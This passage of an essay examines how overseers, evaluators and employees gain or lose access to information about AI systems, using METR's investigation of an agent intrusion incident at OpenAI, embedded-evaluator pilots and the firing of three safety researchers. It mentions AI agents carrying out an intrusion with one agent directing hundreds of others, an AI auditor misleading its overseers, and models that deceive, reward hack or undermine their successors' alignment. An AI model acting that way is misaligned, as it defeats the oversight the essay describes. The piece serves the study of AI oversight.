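When they wrote this in January 2026, they knew of no way for one language model to interpret another's internal calculations. The natural language autoencoder, published four months later, does this to some extent. It weakens their reply but doesn't refute it, because the overseer now has to judge the verbalizer's account as well as the original model's behaviour.

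Rauba and colleagues recommend designing incentives that make honest reporting worthwhile for an agent. They leave open what a contract with a language model would look like.

An overseer can also check a sample of the auditor's work. Suppose an AI auditor delivers 1,000 findings, of which 20 are misleading. A person who checks 50 at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the misleading ones, and can then look more closely at the rest. This only works if the person can recognize a misleading finding. METR's investigators found this difficult because both the agents' messages and the analysis of them were hard to understand without a lot of context.

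An overseer can replace an AI auditor as easily as any other model, and an overseer who distrusts it can have a different developer's model repeat the work. An AI auditor is therefore unlikely to hold power for long, even if it misleads people for a while. But the overseer needs access to another model and permission to show it the evidence. METR's investigators used a model that OpenAI supplied. Its safeguards against cyberattacks interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Both changes helped METR a great deal, and METR depended on OpenAI to make them.

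### The company that keeps the weights

The developer has the strongest claim to the power that comes from being needed, because it can withhold the model. If the mechanic in the earlier example were a model owned by one company, that company could charge the factory up to 20,000 for the repair, however well the factory could read the model's activations. The price would fall if a second company offered an equally good model, or if the factory could run its own copy.

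The developer also controls who may look inside the model. Customers usually get no access, and outside evaluators have to negotiate for it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

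The Decoder summarizes a list METR published of what investigators would need after such an incident. METR's own investigation at OpenAI offers a comparison.

| What METR says investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts with the written reasoning, most of them missing small parts |
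| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the training was outside the agreed scope |

Deactivating the model was a reasonable precaution, but it meant METR couldn't test how the model would behave in slightly different situations. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were any good. An overseer would want answers to all of these before trusting the next model.

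More access changed the investigators' conclusions. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a much larger set intended to cover every agent that had used the board during the incident. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, was the name of an agent that had directed hundreds of others.

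OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report and limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from cases noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR accepted no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions, but says in a footnote that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

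That footnote describes a dependence like the one Crozier found in the monopoly, where production workers stayed on good terms with their own maintenance man because they would need him again. Evaluators have a similar reason to be tactful. But they also have something to offer, because a developer that wants the public to believe its account of an incident needs a credible outsider to examine it. The outsider can decline or can publish the restrictions. METR described the limits on its work in considerable detail.

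On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It aims instead to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

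OpenAI followed a month later, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to agreed areas. The team will look for models trying to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, both in training and in use inside the company. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, another group that studies AI behaviour, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

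In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the promise, but he welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners and hopes it will lead to more. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

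These arrangements are better than testing a finished model for a few days. But the developer still chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see and publish, and customers and regulators learn mostly what is published at the end. In Crozier and Friedberg's terms, this uncertainty is artificial, so a law could reduce it even if interpretability made no further progress. Developers could fairly object to opening everything, because a leak of weights or security details could do serious harm. That risk is a reason to choose and supervise inspectors carefully, but it doesn't show that the developer must choose them.

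### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer is also made up of employees who know different things, and somebody decides what they may tell outsiders. A dispute over this became public on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not say what information was involved. It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

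The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

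The two accounts are partly compatible. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what its employees may pass on, and someone can break such a rule while trying to help an investigation. A company can also enforce a rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy said. The public is therefore much like an overseer who has a model's explanation of its conduct but not the records.

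The letter also warned that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, internally and externally, may have made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety. No one has published evidence on whether this happened. If it did, it would matter to evaluators even if their formal access stayed the same, because an outsider often doesn't know what data exists or what to ask until an employee mentions it. METR's investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They found the researchers they spoke to helpful and forthcoming.

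OpenAI and METR stayed in contact, and METR is one of the four evaluators in the November pilot. OpenAI lists protocols for discussions with employees, resolving disputes and publication. How much the evaluators learn will still depend partly on whether employees feel free to point out things nobody has asked about.
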